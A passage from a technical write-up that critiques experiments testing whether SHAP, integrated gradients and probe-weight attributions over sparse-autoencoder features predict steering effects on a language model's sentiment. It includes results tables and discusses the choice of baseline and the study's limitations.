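| Linear, raw probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Nonlinear, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
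| Nonlinear, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Nonlinear, gradient times difference | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Agreement among attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them predicts the effects of steering. The three methods always give identical scores for a linear probe, so their agreement in that case provides no evidence.

Of the scores, only the raw weights predicted the direction of the effect. For a linear probe, these weights are the gradients, and gradients suit an experiment that raises each feature by an amount that doesn't depend on its current activation.

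The averaged scores did badly here at least partly because of the baseline. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is

$$w_i\,(\bar{f}_i - \bar{b}_i)$$

where *w_i* is its weight, *f̄_i* is its average activation in the 2,000 scored sentences, and *b̄_i* is its average in the background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the scored sentences. If its background average happens to be 0.48, its score is 0.04. If the background average is 0.52, its score is −0.04.

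Mueller and colleagues' baseline of zero avoids this problem, because the weight times the average activation always has the same sign as the weight. Averaging over only positive reviews, with all reviews as the background, would also leave a meaningful difference. The −0.054 therefore doesn't show that averaged gradient times activation fails to predict direction.

### One sentence or the average?

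Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested whether a feature's SHAP score in one sentence predicts its effect there better than its average score does. For each of 100 sentences, they took the 20 features with the largest scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average scores, set each to zero, and correlated the effects with both kinds of score:

| Probe and features | Size, one sentence | Size, average | Direction, one sentence | Direction, average |
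|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear, all | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Nonlinear, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Across all features, the single-sentence scores predicted the size of the effect much better than the average scores did. But many features with large average scores were inactive in any given sentence, so zeroing them did nothing. Among active features, the advantage disappeared for the linear probe, and the average scores did better for the nonlinear one. The average can therefore be a better guide to how much an active feature matters, perhaps because it is less noisy.

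The single-sentence scores kept their advantage in predicting direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but their baseline could also explain this. An active feature is usually above its background average, so its score in that sentence usually has the same sign as its weight. Averaging over all the sentences mostly cancels the feature's differences from its background average. The very small p-values don't rule out chance, because all 100 sentences share the same average scores, so an accidental pattern in those scores affects the result for every sentence.

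The experiment covers one small model, one SAE and one task. It measures sentiment with only two words, so it could miss a feature that makes the model write "great" or "boring". The probes take the SAE's own features as input, so their gradients contain no information about how later layers respond. Because the 116 features exclude any that are active in fewer than 5% of sentences, the results can't show how much averaging hurts those rarer features.

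### Inserted and deleted words

In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added "it was" followed by a sentiment word. They then checked whether attribution gave higher scores to features whose activations had changed than to randomly chosen ones. On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

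| Edit | Single-sentence SHAP | Averaged scores | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Word deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

Attribution found the features affected by an insertion fairly well, but did little better than chance for deletions. The difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the failure on deletions isn't simply because the model didn't respond. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by a small amount each.

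The position of the edit may also matter, because the inserted words are always at the end, next to the token the probe reads, while a deleted word can be anywhere in the sentence. Since the averaged scores are the same for every pair of sentences, their 0.792 can't come from information about what changed in a particular sentence. They may do well because similar added clauses keep changing the same features.

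Deletions are also hard for gradient times activation with a zero baseline. A feature that was active only because of the deleted word is inactive in the edited sentence, so it scores zero there. Scoring the original sentence too and taking the difference would give that feature credit.
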